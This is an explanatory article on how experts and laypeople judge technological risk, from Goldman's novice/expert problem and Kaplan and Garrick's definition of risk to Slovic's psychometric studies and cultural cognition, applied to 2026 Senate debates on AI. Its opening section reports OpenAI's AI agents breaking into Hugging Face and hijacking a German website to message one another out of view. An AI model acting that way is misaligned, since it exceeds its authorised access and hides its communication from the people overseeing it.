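# Expert and lay judgement of technological risk, and its influence on AI opinion and policy

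## What expert and lay judgement of risk mean, and how they reach policy

People who build or study a technology often judge its dangers differently from people who only live with it. Researchers have compared the two groups on nuclear power, genetic engineering, nanotechnology and, most recently, artificial intelligence (AI). The comparison matters to governments because legislators must decide whose judgement to act on when they write rules for technologies that few of them understand. An AI specialist works or has trained in building or studying AI systems. A layperson has no specialist training in the technology in question, so nearly all legislators are laypeople on most technical subjects.

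United States senators heard about the dangers of AI at two events in September 2026. The first was a private briefing convened by Senator Bernie Sanders. Stan (2026), in *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers*, listed three speakers: Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind current AI; the physicist Max Tegmark; and Ajeya Cotra, who had investigated a break-in by OpenAI's AI agents at Hugging Face, a firm that hosts AI models. Two weeks later, the same break-in dominated a Senate subcommittee hearing on attacks by AI agents. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, declined an invitation to testify, according to the subcommittee's chairman, whom Liu (2026) cited in *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*. Senators at either event could hardly check a speaker's account by rerunning the agents. The Federation of American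 Scientists objects to this position in *I Want My OTA* (2026), arguing that Congress should not have to rely solely on "the sparknotes from a salesman". Congress once had its own office for making sense of new technologies, and Tudor (2026) calls for its return in *It's Time to Bring Back Congress's Nerd Squad*.

Philosophers call this the novice/expert problem. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asks how a novice who has to remain a novice can justifiably trust one of two rival experts over the other. Much of an expert's argument consists of what Goldman calls esoteric statements, whose truth only someone inside the field can assess. A novice may understand such a statement and still have no way to check it. A later reply to Goldman, *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, describes the two strategies that remain: assess the issue, or assess the people testifying about it. It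 calls the first extremely unpromising for a novice, since the experts' training gives them a large head start.

For assessing the people, Goldman lists five kinds of evidence:

- the arguments the experts give, including how they answer each other
- how many other experts agree with each
- what third parties think of their competence, including formal credentials
- their interests and biases
- their track records

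All five can mislead. If an expert rebuts every point her rival makes and the rival rebuts none of hers, even a listener who cannot follow the rebuttals has some reason to favour her, but a well-coached witness can give the same impression. The test also needs both sides to be present, so it could not be used in Altman's absence. Interests are no easier to judge. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* reports that when staff of the AI company Anthropic warned of human extinction in September 2026, some people saw a communications blunder and others saw marketing in the weeks before a stock-market listing.

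### Likelihood, severity and acceptability

Legislators have to know what the experts disagree about before they choose whom to believe. "Is it risky?" combines three questions: how likely a harm is, how bad it would be, and whether the benefits justify it.

The usual technical definition of risk covers likelihood and severity. Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, drew it up with nuclear power much in mind. A risk analysis, in their account, says what can happen, how likely that is, and what the consequences would be if it did. They write the answer as a set of triplets,

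R = {(sᵢ, pᵢ, xᵢ)}, i = 1, 2, …, N,

where sᵢ is a scenario, pᵢ its probability and xᵢ the damage it would do. The risk is the whole list. Kaplan and Garrick reject the common formula "probability times consequence", because it treats a rare disaster and a frequent mishap as the same thing. A one-in-a-million chance of killing a million people and the certain death of one person both come to an expected toll of one, and few legislators would regard them as equivalent. Usage among professionals is still loose. Elisabeth Paté-Cornell, a risk analyst writing for the Hoover Institution, notes that "risk" can also mean simply the probability that a system fails in a given period. Two witnesses who both tell a committee that the risk is small may therefore be making quite different claims.

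Kaplan and Garrick argue that no risk is acceptable in isolation, so the list of triplets alone cannot show whether a risk is acceptable. A rational person takes on a risk only for the benefits that come with it, and refuses it if the same benefits are available more safely or if a small outlay would reduce the danger. A much larger risk may be acceptable if it brings larger benefits. The choice is therefore always between whole options, including doing nothing, each with its own costs, benefits and risks.

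Technical knowledge bears most directly on likelihood, because the probability a person assigns depends on what they know. Kaplan and Garrick give the example of a man in Los Angeles who didn't know that people had put a rattlesnake in his mailbox. He would have said that reaching in for his post wasn't risky, but anyone who knew about the snake would have said it was. Specialists know more of the facts that bear on such judgements. Following the physicist E. T. Jaynes, Kaplan and Garrick also hold that two rational people with exactly the same information must assign the same probability. On that view, people who disagree about a likelihood can in principle reach agreement by pooling their evidence.

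Kaplan and Garrick's method of combining evidence works better for turbines than for AI catastrophe. It uses Bayes' theorem, in which an analyst starts with a prior probability and revises it according to how well each possible answer predicts the observations. With years of operating records from many similar power plants, the data soon outweigh the prior. AI catastrophe has never happened, and the technology changes every few months, so the result depends mostly on the prior. Two well-informed specialists can therefore still disagree widely even if both calculate correctly.

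Judging severity requires other knowledge. How many people a cyberattack on a power grid would hurt depends on hospitals, backup generators and repair crews, and a machine-learning researcher may know very little about these. Judging severity also brings in values, because damage comes in several kinds. Kaplan and Garrick treat loss of life and loss of property as separate dimensions, and anyone who wants a single ranking has to decide how to weigh one against the other.

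Whether a risk is acceptable depends mostly on values, so pooling evidence will not settle it. Liu reported that senators at the hearing Altman declined to attend disagreed over whether slowing AI down would hand China the lead. Whether China would overtake is a factual question, but how much added danger a national lead is worth is a value judgement, on which specialists have no more authority than other citizens. A witness can answer both questions in one sentence, and a legislator who defers to the whole answer lets the witness decide how much danger is acceptable, which is the legislator's job.

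### Three kinds of expertise

Different kinds of expertise are just as easy to confuse. Goldman defines an expert as someone with an extensive fund of true beliefs in a domain and the skill to apply them to new questions in it, so expertise is specific to a domain. Knowing how an AI system works is one competence. Knowing how such systems affect hospitals, labour markets or elections is another, held mostly by economists, doctors and political scientists. A third is forecasting, the skill of putting accurate probabilities on future events. Some researchers study superforecasters, who are chosen for their past accuracy on short-range questions, whatever their field. A domain expert has recognised knowledge of the field a question is about, which for many questions about AI is not computer science.

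Hinton's best-known forecast shows that someone can understand a technology very well and still misjudge its effects. In 2016 he told a machine-learning conference in Toronto that people should stop training radiologists, the doctors who interpret medical scans. He said it was "completely obvious" that AI would do the job better than people within five years, or ten at most. Few people knew more about how neural networks recognise images. Ten years later the number of active radiologists in the United States had grown by about 10%, according to an economist quoted by Quiroz-Gutierrez in *A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete*. Their average salary had reached $571,000, and 1,470 radiology vacancies had been open for more than 60 days.

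The reasons had little to do with neural networks. Medicare and Medicaid, the main public health insurers, pay for a scan only if a licensed physician makes the final reading. Nobody has settled who is responsible when an AI system misses a diagnosis. Radiologists also advise other doctors, monitor patients and, in some specialties, carry out procedures, so software that speeds up scan reading gives them more time for their other work. An ageing and better-insured population also wanted more care. Much of this explanation comes from Christoph Herpfer, an economist who studies physician labour markets and does not build AI.

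The episode supports only limited conclusions. Hinton said in 2025 that he had been speaking only of image analysis, and the growth in radiologists' numbers does not show that he was wrong about that, since rising demand could hide a good deal of automation. A single missed forecast is also weak evidence about anyone's skill. *Geoffrey Hinton said to stop training radiologists* (Jones, 2026) draws a lesson in humility about which jobs AI will erase, which seems about right. For a senator who heard Hinton in September 2026, it matters which kind of expertise each claim requires. Whether an AI system could evade the people monitoring it is a question much closer to Hinton's own field than hospital staffing is. Estimating when that might happen, and how probable it is, also requires skill in forecasting, and his standing as a scientist is weaker evidence of that.

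### What a probability means, and how to score one

Of the three competences, only forecasting has a simple public test. A forecaster is calibrated if events she gives an 80% probability happen about 80% of the time, and likewise for other probabilities. The Brier score measures accuracy more broadly. It is the average, over all forecasts, of the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better, and a perfect score is 0.

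Suppose three people forecast the same ten events, five in group X and five in group Y. Four of the events in X happen, and one in Y.

| Forecaster | Probability given to each event in X | Probability given to each event in Y | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 50% | 0.25 |
| B | 80% | 20% | 0.16 |
| C | 100% | 0% | 0.20 |

B's forecasts missed by 0.2 eight times and by 0.8 twice, so B's score is (8 × 0.04 + 2 × 0.64) / 10 = 0.16. A's forecasts are perfectly calibrated, since half of the ten events happened, but they are useless for telling one event from another. C sorted the events exactly as B did but scored worse because C was overconfident, and each forecast that was certain and wrong added a full point to the total before averaging.

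Both measures need many forecasts with known outcomes. There are none for extinction risk from AI, the probability that AI causes human extinction, and if extinction did occur, nobody would be left to score the forecasts. Suppose one specialist puts the risk at 10% over the next ten years and another at 0.1%, and the ten years pass without extinction. Their Brier scores on the question are 0.01 and 0.000001, both excellent. Survival was only about 1.1 times as probable on the second specialist's forecast as on the first's (0.999 against 0.9), so it is only weak evidence for the second forecast over the first.

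An extinction figure is therefore a degree of belief, not a measured rate. Kaplan and Garrick call a degree of belief a "probability" and reserve "frequency" for the result of repeated trials. They explain probability with a basket of coupons numbered 1 to 1,000, from which one is drawn blindfold. Someone who gives extinction a 10% chance is as confident of it as of drawing a coupon numbered 100 or lower. This comparison gives theَ figure a clear meaning, and Kaplan and Garrick insist that it also makes the figure useful, because there is nothing to use except probability when data run short. It does not make the figure well founded. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* reported that Hinton has put the chance at 10–20% and has also said that anyone who offers such a number is making a "wild guess".

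Survey estimates of AI risk are also hard to interpret, partly because they can refer to different outcomes. Axios found that some people use "p(doom)", the AI industry's shorthand, to mean the chance of extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or humanity's loss of control over society. Many surveys also combine extinction and permanent loss of human control in a single question. The time limit matters too, because a 10% chance within a decade is a much stronger claim than a 10% chance at any time. The choice of average can also change the result. If nine respondents say 1% and the tenth says 91%, the mean is 10% and the median is 1%, and a newspaper could report either as what experts believe. Both figures describe only the opinions of the people who answered, and neither measures how firmly they hold them.

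### From a specialist's belief to a rule

A specialist's judgement has to go through several steps before it can change a law, and information can be lost at each one. The specialist forms a belief and states it, the public and legislators weigh it, and an institution, usually a legislature or a regulator, turns it into a rule.

When people are forming their beliefs, the typical danger is that they copy one another. Goldman imagines a guru whose followers adopt all his opinions, and points out that their number adds nothing to his credibility. AI specialists don't defer to anyone so completely, but they read the same papers and talk to the same colleagues. If fifty of them put a risk at 10% because one respected researcher did, their agreement gives a legislator no more evidence than that researcher's estimate alone.

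People who know about a risk may not disclose what they know. In May 2026 a group of OpenAI's agents hijacked a German website and used it to post messages to one another. The public learned of it in September from Reuters, which reported that OpenAI officials had known for weeks and kept it secret, as Irwin (2026) relates in *Congress goes quiet as AI safety concerns mount*. Companies hold much of the evidence about how their systems misbehave, so outside specialists have to estimate the risk without whatever the companies withhold.

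Listeners can take a fully stated belief to mean something different from what the speaker meant. According to Axios, a p(doom) of 10% can be shorthand inside an AI laboratory for enormous uncertainty about a technology without precedent. People outside hear it as they would hear an aircraft maker admit to a one-in-ten chance of catastrophe. They are partly right, since on Kaplan and Garrick's definition a sincere 10% means the same degree of confidence whatever it rests on. But the percentage doesn't show how easily the estimate could change. An aircraft maker's figure would rest on test flights and failure records, whereas a few months of new evidence could move a p(doom) a long way in either direction.

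Even when legislators believe a warning, they still have to negotiate a law. In mid-September 2026 the heads of the leading AI companies appeared to agree that regulation was needed, but Congress had no consensus, as Gold and Wu (2026) reported in *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress*. OpenAI was the strongest supporter of bipartisan talks in the Senate Commerce Committee. Anthropic, Democrats and AI safety groups were sceptical because they thought the talks risked leaving the industry to police itself. Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* that the talks had stalled by the end of the month, and that it was unclear whether senators would even introduce a joint bill before the November election.

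## How experts and laypeople estimate the size of known risks

Governments record how many people die each year of asthma, drowning or strokes, so researchers can check people's beliefs about these hazards against the records. *Judged Frequency of Lethal Events* (Lichtenstein, Slovic and colleagues, 1978) did this for 41 causes of death in the United States. The researchers showed 106 pairs of causes to 111 college students and 77 members of the League of Women Voters, a civic organisation whose local members the researchers considered among the best-informed people in town. For each pair, participants said which cause killed more people and how many times more.

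Most people could tell which of two causes of death was more common if it killed at least twice as many people as the other. Students chose correctly 71% of the time and League members 77%. Both groups were much worse at estimating how much more common it was. The typical student's ratios were wrong by a factor of about 22, and the typical League member's by about 18. Strokes killed 85% more people than all accidents combined, but only 20% of the students and 23% of the League members chose strokes as the more common cause of death.

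In another experiment, 39 people learned that motor accidents killed about 50,000 Americans a year and then estimated the yearly deaths from each of the other 40 causes. The averages below are geometric means, which a few extreme answers do not distort much.

| Cause of death | Recorded deaths a year | Average estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Botulism | 2 | 379 |
| Tornado | 90 | 688 |
| Flood | 205 | 863 |
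| Asthma | 1,886 | 769 |
| Homicide | 18,860 | 8,441 |
| Diabetes | 38,950 | 2,138 |
| Stroke | 209,100 | 10,668 |
| Heart disease | 738,000 | 25,900 |

People overestimated deaths from causes that killed fewer than roughly 800 people a year and underestimated deaths from more common causes. They also gave higher estimates for dramatic causes than for less dramatic ones of similar frequency. Participants thought floods killed more people than asthma, although asthma killed nine times as many. The absolute numbers depended partly on the figure people started from. A second group, told only that electrocution killed 1,000 people a year, gave lower estimates for most causes, but the two groups overestimated and underestimated nearly the same causes.

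Lichtenstein and her colleagues attributed much of this to the availability heuristic, the habit of judging how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. Newspapers supply many of the examples. In about six months of issues, the local paper reported homicides 9.6 times as often as suicides, although suicide killed more people. Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1980), in *Facts vs. Fears*, described a follow-up with two newspapers on opposite coasts. Even with the true death rates held constant, people's estimates correlated at 0.89 and 0.85 with the number of deaths each paper reported. They cautioned that editors may also print what readers already think important. Students who had read an explanation of the availability bias estimated no better than students who hadn't.

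### Thirty hazards and two factors

Someone can know how many people a technology kills and still think it riskier than one that kills more. Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein investigated this in psychometric studies, in which people rate many hazards on the same scales so that researchers can find what makes a hazard seem risky. Four groups rated 30 activities and technologies, including nuclear power, pesticides, surgery, swimming and power mowers. The groups were League of Women Voters members, college students, members of the Active Club (business and professional people who do community work), and 15 experts from varied backgrounds.

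*Rating the Risks* (1979) describes how each person ordered the hazards from least to most risky, gave the least risky a score of 10, and scored the rest in proportion, so that 200 meant twenty times as risky. The instructions defined risk as the risk of dying, across American society as a whole. League members and students ranked nuclear power the riskiest, while the Active Club ranked it eighth and the experts twentieth. The experts saw more risk than laypeople did in X-rays, surgery, swimming and non-nuclear electric power.

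The researchers then compared the ratings with technical estimates of annual deaths, which were available for 25 of the hazards. The experts' ratings correlated with deaths at 0.92, where 1 is a perfect straight-line relationship, and the lay groups' ratings at between 0.50 and 0.62. The death figures for nuclear power came from uncertain calculations about processes that nobody fully understood, rather than from counts, so on that item the experts were agreeing with other experts' estimates.

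To find out what else laypeople had in mind, the researchers had all four groups rate each hazard on nine further scales. Fox-Glassman and Weber (2016), who later repeated the work, give the wording of the scales in *What makes risk acceptable?*. The groups rated whether people take on the risk voluntarily, whether death is immediate or delayed, how well those exposed understand the risk, how well scientists understand it, and how far personal skill can prevent harm. They also rated whether the risk is new, whether it kills people one at a time or in large numbers, whether people can think about it calmly or feel a gut-level dread, and how likely a mishap is to be fatal.

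Many of the ratings were correlated. For example, people tended to see voluntary risks as familiar and controllable. Factor analysis, a statistical method that looks for a few dimensions underlying many ratings, reduced the nine scales to two. One was dread, which combined catastrophe, likely death and the gut feeling of dread. The other was unfamiliarity, which the researchers called "unknown risk". It described hazards that were new, involuntary, delayed in their effects, and poorly understood by both scientists and the people exposed. In later studies with more scales, the dread dimension also included lack of control and an unfair division of risks and benefits.

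Nuclear power scored at or near the bad end of every scale. X-rays also expose people to radiation, but respondents saw them as more familiar, more voluntary, less dreaded and less likely to kill many people at once. The possibility of catastrophe seems to account for most of the difference. Respondents estimated deaths from nuclear power in an average year and then how many times worse a disastrous year would be. Almost 40% of the answers implied more than 10,000 deaths in a disastrous year, and over a quarter implied 100,000 or more. The Reactor Safety Study, a federal assessment from 1975, had estimated that the worst credible accident would cause 3,300 prompt deaths, not counting later cancers. It estimated the chance of such an accident at about one in two million per year with 100 reactors running.

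A layperson who ranked nuclear power first might not have misjudged how many people it was killing at the time. The researchers could predict the League members' and students' risk ratings almost perfectly from dread, lethality and estimated deaths in normal and disastrous years. None of the nine characteristics was related to the experts' risk ratings, although the experts described the hazards' characteristics much as everyone else did. They too saw nuclear power as dreaded and involuntary, but apparently did not count that as part of its risk.

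Slovic and his colleagues concluded that experts use "risk" to mean something close to expected annual deaths, whereas laypeople also weigh control, fairness and the chance of catastrophe. If so, much of the disagreement is about what should count towards risk, and more facts would not settle it. Giving weight to catastrophe also fits Kaplan and Garrick's definition of risk, which distinguishes rare disasters from frequent mishaps. But vivid accidents are easy to imagine, so people who give catastrophe extra weight may also overestimate its probability.

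The meaning given to "risk" affects budgets. Ann Bostrom's *Risk Perceptions* (1997) describes a 1987 study in which experts for the US Environmental Protection Agency ranked indoor radon and workers' exposure to chemicals highest among 31 environmental problems. Respondents to opinion polls from about the same time ranked chemical waste and water pollution highest. An agency that followed its experts could spend as much on radon as on cleaning up toxic waste sites.

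When Fox-Glassman and Weber gave the original 30 hazards to 83 Americans recruited online in 2013, the order of perceived risk had hardly changed in 35 years, with handguns first and nuclear power second. The same two factors still explained perceived risk, but dread now mattered more.

The Swedish psychologist Lennart Sjöberg argued that results like these make the factors look more powerful than they are. The researchers averaged each group's ratings before analysing them, which removes most of the disagreement between individuals. Dread can explain why nuclear power scores higher than X-rays on average, but little of why some people fear reactors and others don't. Fox-Glassman and Weber's participants disagreed considerably about perceived risk, scoring only 0.37 on a measure of agreement that runs from 0 to 1, where 1 means that everyone gives the same ranking.

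Defenders of the approach can reply that it was designed to explain differences between hazards, for which averages are the right data. That answers the complaint about averaging, but it also limits the studies' use to a legislator whose constituents disagree about the same reactor. Whether a study compares hazards or people, a correlation between dread and perceived risk doesn't show that dread came first, because a person who already believes a technology is dangerous may dread it for that reason.

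### Were the experts really different?

There is much less evidence for the claim about experts than for the claim about laypeople. Rowe and Wright's *Differences in expert and lay judgements of risk* (2001) reviewed the nine studies that had compared the two groups and found little evidence that experts judge risk differently from the public, or more accurately.

Their doubt about accuracy is easy to justify, because only one of the nine studies, the comparison with 15 experts, had checked the answers against actual death rates. Wright, Bolger and Rowe (2009), in *Expert Judgement of Probability and Risk*, add that hardly anyone could be an expert in all of mountain climbing, nuclear power and spray cans, and that the participants had to rate "risk", not deaths. If laypeople took "risk" to mean more than deaths, as Slovic and his colleagues themselves believed, the gap between 0.92 and 0.50–0.62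 may largely show that the two groups answered different questions, and it doesn't show that laypeople knew less about what kills people.

Rowe and Wright's other conclusion needs careful reading, because most of the nine studies did report that experts and laypeople gave different answers. The experts usually saw less risk. The two exceptions were a study of hazards in North Sea oil and gas production and a study of the political riskiness of countries, in which undergraduates' ratings came close to those of professional analysts. The other studies could not show that expertise caused the difference.

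The experts differed from the laypeople in ways other than expertise that also affect how people see risk, which confounds the comparison. *Aviation Risk Perception* (Thomson, Önkal and colleagues, 2004) gives the example of a Dutch study of the millennium bug, which people feared would make computers fail when the year changed to 2000. Of the computer experts, 93% were men, against 63% of the laypeople. The experts were also ten years younger on average and more than twice as likely to be highly educated. If men tend to see less risk than women whatever their training, a mostly male group of experts will see less risk than the public even if their training made no difference.

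Bostrom cites work by Richard Barke and Hank Jenkins-Smith, who found that among scientists, women and younger people favoured more cautious assumptions for setting policy than their colleagues did. A legislator has reason to defer to experts if they disagree with the public because they know more, but the disagreement may instead come from who enters the profession and only reflect how much risk those people are willing to accept.

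Matching the groups can help, but it also limits what a study can show. Computer experts at the time were mostly young, educated men, so comparing them only with other young, educated men would reveal little about how the profession differed from the public as a whole.

### Underwriters, pilots and toxicologists

Wright, Bolger and Rowe (2002) looked for a fairer test of accuracy in *An empirical test of the relative validity of expert and lay judgements of risk*. They compared life insurance underwriters, who assess applicants' chances of dying, with university students, and asked for frequencies of death instead of "risk" so that both groups would answer the same question. Participants estimated how likely a person is to die of each condition, and how likely someone who has the condition is to die of it. They did this both directly and by comparing conditions in pairs.

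The students and the underwriters both put the hazards in roughly the right order, and both overestimated the chances of death. The students' direct estimates were no worse than the underwriters'. In the paired comparisons, the underwriters were better at judging how many times more likely one cause of death was than another, although both groups underestimated the differences. The underwriters did slightly better on several measures, but the groups were not matched on age or background, so this advantage may not be due to training.

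Wright and his colleagues think professional experience helped so little because underwriters rarely find out whether they were right. Their employers train them to agree with senior underwriters, and a bad decision may come to light only when a customer dies 20 years into a 25-year policy. Weather forecasters, who learn within days whether it rained, give very accurate probabilities. On this account, expertise improves judgement only when the task resembles the expert's real work and the expert gets regular, usable feedback. Exposure alone isn't enough. Blackjack dealers see thousands of hands a week, yet one study found them no better than laypeople at judging how often certain hands come up, perhaps because they had no reason to pay attention.

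Turkish army helicopter pilots get feedback on accidents, because a committee investigates each one and sends its findings to every unit. Thomson and colleagues compared 36 experienced pilots with 28 trainees, all Turkish men who had attended the same military academy. Each man rated the riskiness of 13 kinds of incident from 0 to 100, and the researchers compared the ratings with how often each kind had occurred.

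The experienced pilots' ratings had an average correlation of 0.29 with the true frequencies, while the trainees' ratings had a correlation of −0.04, which is no better than chance. The pilots gave lower ratings than the trainees to bird strikes, lightning and electrical failures, none of which appeared in the accident record. This is better evidence for expertise than the underwriter study offers, but the pilots were about eleven years older than the trainees, and the trainees were not ordinary members of the public. The comparison also tests only frequency, which is one part of risk. Among equally common incidents, the pilots gave higher ratings to those more likely to injure or kill, which is sensible but lowers their score on such a test.

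Most chemicals have no comparable accident record, so toxicologists usually have to rely on animal experiments, often at much higher doses, to estimate the danger to people. *Intuitive toxicology* (Neil, Malmfors and Slovic, 1992) surveyed members of the Society of Toxicology and the public about the basic ideas of the field. The two groups differed widely. For instance, toxicologists saw similar risks in prescription drugs and other chemicals, while laypeople thought well of the drugs and badly of the other chemicals.

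Toxicologists also disagreed among themselves. Their answers varied by whether they worked in industry, universities or government, and they were sharply divided over whether animal studies can predict a chemical's effects on people, a central question in their discipline. A layperson who doubts a safety claim based on animal tests therefore shares that doubt with many toxicologists. Neil and colleagues concluded that disputes over chemicals may result as much from the limits of the science as from public misunderstanding.

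Barke and Jenkins-Smith found a similar split over nuclear power and radioactive waste. University scientists saw greater risks than scientists who worked as business consultants, and life scientists saw greater risks than other scientists did. These surveys can't show whether the job changes scientists' judgement or scientists choose jobs that suit what they already think. A committee that hears only from industry scientists, or only from one discipline, can mistake that group's view for what scientists in general think.

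### Hazards with no accident record

Expert estimates are weakest where there are no death counts to check them against. In the 1970s nuclear power and recombinant DNA research, an early form of genetic engineering, were both too new for a useful record of serious accidents. Slovic and colleagues explain that engineers instead estimated the risk of a reactor accident with a fault tree, a diagram that traces an accident back to the failures that could cause it. The engineers gave each failure a probability and combined the probabilities. The calculation depends on someone's judgement about which failures to include, even though it looks objective.

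People are poor at noticing what a fault tree leaves out. In one experiment, Slovic and his colleagues showed students a fault tree of the reasons a car might not start. Some students saw the whole tree, while others saw versions missing several main branches and had to allow for them under "all other problems". In one version, the share of failures students assigned to that category should have risen from about 8% to 47%, but it only doubled. Professional mechanics with an average of 15 years' experience were almost as insensitive to the missing branches.

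Experts can also be too sure of their estimates. In another study, seven internationally known engineers predicted how high an embankment could go before the clay beneath it gave way. Each gave a range that was supposed to have a 50% chance of containing the answer, and none of the ranges did. In an official review of the Reactor Safety Study, the reviewers were "certain" that its margins of error were too narrow, though they could not say by how much.

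John Holdren, a critic of nuclear power, argued more generally that reactors are so complex that any safety analysis may well contain a serious error, and that this possibility makes a tiny calculated probability meaningless. If there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that the analysts missed an important way a disaster could happen, a calculated risk of one in a million is of little use to a legislator. Holdren's argument shows only that the calculation cannot establish that the risk is low, so the true risk may still be low.

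Governments may still treat such estimates as settled. When British cattle were dying of BSE, or "mad cow disease", in the early 1990s, experts had to judge how likely people were to catch it from beef, with no earlier outbreak to go by. Wright and colleagues recount that politicians quoted the experts' predictions selectively to reassure the public. The predictions proved a poor guide to the deaths that followed.

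Without a record, laypeople also lose a check on their estimates, and explaining a risk to them can make it seem greater. Slovic and colleagues imagine an engineer who defends a nuclear waste site by showing that each way it might leak is unlikely. Listeners may come away thinking only that they hadn't realised so many things could go wrong. An actual accident doesn't necessarily bring the two sides closer either. After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979, some people took it as proof that a catastrophe was possible, and others as proof that the safety systems worked.

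## How knowing more changes attitudes to a new technology

When the public opposes a technology, scientists and officials often propose to explain it better. They are relying on the deficit model, the view that people oppose a technology because they know too little about it. Allum, Sturgis and colleagues (2008), in *Science knowledge and attitudes across cultures*, describe the model as blaming resistance on "ignorance, superstition and fear". It drew support from surveys showing that Europeans and Americans knew little textbook science. At the time, scientists feared that a suspicious public would lead governments to cut research budgets.

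If the model is right, people who know more science should like technology more and agree more with experts, and teaching opponents the science should persuade many of them. Surveys can show whether knowledgeable people are more favourable to a technology, but not whether teaching would change anyone's mind, because whatever led people to learn about the technology may also have led them to like it.

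### Science quizzes in 40 countries

Allum and colleagues reanalysed the raw data from 193 national surveys from 40 countries, spanning about 15 years from 1989. Each survey included a short quiz, with items such as whether lasers work by focusing sound waves, and questions on attitudes to science in general or a particular technology. The researchers calculated how strongly quiz scores correlated with favourable attitudes among people of the same age, sex and education.

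The average coefficient was 0.08. Someone who knows more than about 84% of people (one standard deviation above average) would be expected to have a more favourable attitude than about 53%. Even if knowledge caused the whole difference, an information campaign would have to teach people a great deal to change opinion slightly.

The link varied with the subject. The table adds up the coefficients in the researchers' statistical model for each combination of quiz and attitude.

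| Attitude towards | General science quiz | Biology and genetics quiz |
|---|---|---|
| Science in general | 0.14 | 0.09 |
| Nuclear power | 0.12 | no data |
| Genetic medicine | 0.22 | 0.12 |
| Genetically modified food | 0.03 | 0.07 |
| Environmental science | −0.03 | 0.12 |

The figures for genetic medicine are imprecise, and the researchers could not distinguish them from those for science in general. For genetically modified (GM) food, general scientific knowledge made almost no difference to support, while people who knew more biology were slightly more supportive. Knowledge of the subject seems to matter more than general scientific education, though both effects are small.

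A favourable attitude is also not always better informed. The environmental questions included whether science will solve environmental problems "with little change to our way of life". A person who knows a lot about the environment could reasonably say no, and that answer would count against the deficit model.

The small positive link between knowledge and attitudes to science is well supported. Allum and colleagues found little variation between countries, and *Testing the cultural-invariance hypothesis* (Sturgis, Brunton-Smith and colleagues, 2024) found a positive correlation in all but one of 144 countries. But Allum and colleagues deliberately offered no causal explanation. They also cited a 1992 British study in which well-informed people held both the most positive and the most negative views of agricultural biotechnology, a division that an average near zero can hide.

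### Nanotechnology

Nanotechnology, the engineering of materials at the scale of atoms and molecules, let researchers study public attitudes before most people had formed any. At the end of 2006, 53% of Americans had heard nothing about it and another 28% had heard just a little.

Nanotechnology specialists worried more than the public about pollution and new health problems. Scheufele, Corley and colleagues (2007), in *Scientists worry about some risks more than the public*, put the same questions to 1,015 American adults and 363 frequently cited nanotechnology researchers. More than 30% of the researchers thought human health might be at risk, compared with 20% of the public, according to Patheos' *Nanotech* (2007). The researchers also expected more benefits than the public did, and they worried less about lost privacy, lost jobs, terrorism, an arms race and self-replicating robots.

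Scheufele explained that the scientists were saying nobody had done the research, not reporting known dangers. Learned societies had been calling for more safety studies and environmental groups had been lobbying regulators, but the public noticed little of this, and news coverage was mostly positive. So the specialists were more cautious because they knew how little was known about the risks. The deficit model doesn't account for this because it assumes that the facts are reassuring.

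*Risks and nanotechnology* (Siegrist, Wiek and colleagues, 2007), a Swiss study, found that the public was more concerned than experts. It compared 375 laypeople with a convenience sample of only 46 experts, so it is weaker evidence about experts as a group. The Swiss and American results may also be compatible, because the American scientists too were less worried than the public about most of the risks listed.

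Polls kept finding that laypeople who had heard of nanotechnology liked it better than those who hadn't. Some researchers concluded that support would grow as more people heard of it. *The Future of Nanotechnology Risk Perceptions* (Kahan, Braman and colleagues, 2008) found the same link in a survey of about 1,500 Americans. Of those who had heard "some" or "a lot" about nanotechnology, 81% thought its benefits would outweigh its risks, compared with 47% of the other respondents.

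The people who had heard of nanotechnology were also less worried about private gun ownership, mad cow disease, the internet and gay marriage. Learning about nanotechnology is unlikely to have made them less worried about these unrelated issues. Kahan and colleagues suspected that something else made these people both relaxed about risk and curious about new technology, and proposed that it was partly their values.

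The researchers measured values on two scales, one from hierarchical (comfortable with ranks and established authority) to egalitarian, and the other from individualist (opposed to collective interference in people's choices) to communitarian. Cultural cognition is the tendency to judge facts and experts by how well they fit one's group values. On this theory, hierarchical individualists play down industrial risks because accepting them would justify restrictions on business, while egalitarian communitarians readily believe in those risks because they already distrust business. Individualists were more likely to have heard of nanotechnology, even after the researchers controlled for education, sex, race and income.

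To test the effect of information, the researchers gave about 350 other people two extra paragraphs. One described possible benefits, such as stronger materials and new treatments for disease, and the other possible harms, such as damage from breathing in particles. Everyone then rated the balance of benefits and risks from 1 to 4, with higher numbers meaning more benefit.

The average was 2.66 without the paragraphs and 2.65 with them. Among hierarchical individualists, however, it was higher with the paragraphs (2.81) than without them (2.65), while among egalitarian communitarians it was lower (2.57, compared with 2.73). The two groups had begun with almost the same opinion and moved apart after reading the same text. The published version, *Cultural cognition of the risks and benefits of nanotechnology* (2009), reported no support for the idea that familiarity leads to approval.

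The division is evidence against a simple deficit model, but it was small. Each group's average moved by 0.16 on a scale with a range of three points. The researchers used one-tailed tests, which look for a difference only in the predicted direction and make it easier to reach statistical significance. Participants also read only two paragraphs, which gave equal space to benefits and harms, so there was no obvious reason for average support to rise. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about what months of study would do.

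### Climate change and the best-informed citizens

If people rely on their values only because they can't follow the science, values should matter least among those who understand the most. Kahan, Peters and colleagues tested this on climate change with 1,540 American adults in *The polarizing impact of science literacy and numeracy* (2012). Participants answered questions on basic physics and biology, solved 14 mathematical word problems, and rated the risk of climate change from 0 to 10.

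Scientists usually think laypeople worry too much about a risk, but they think laypeople worry too little about climate change. The deficit model therefore predicts that people who know more will worry more about it. They were very slightly less worried, with correlations of −0.05 for science literacy and −0.09 for numeracy. The difference has no practical importance. The Cultural Cognition Project's *Key Insight* reports that the less concerned side averaged 12.6 correct answers out of 22 and the more concerned side 12.3.

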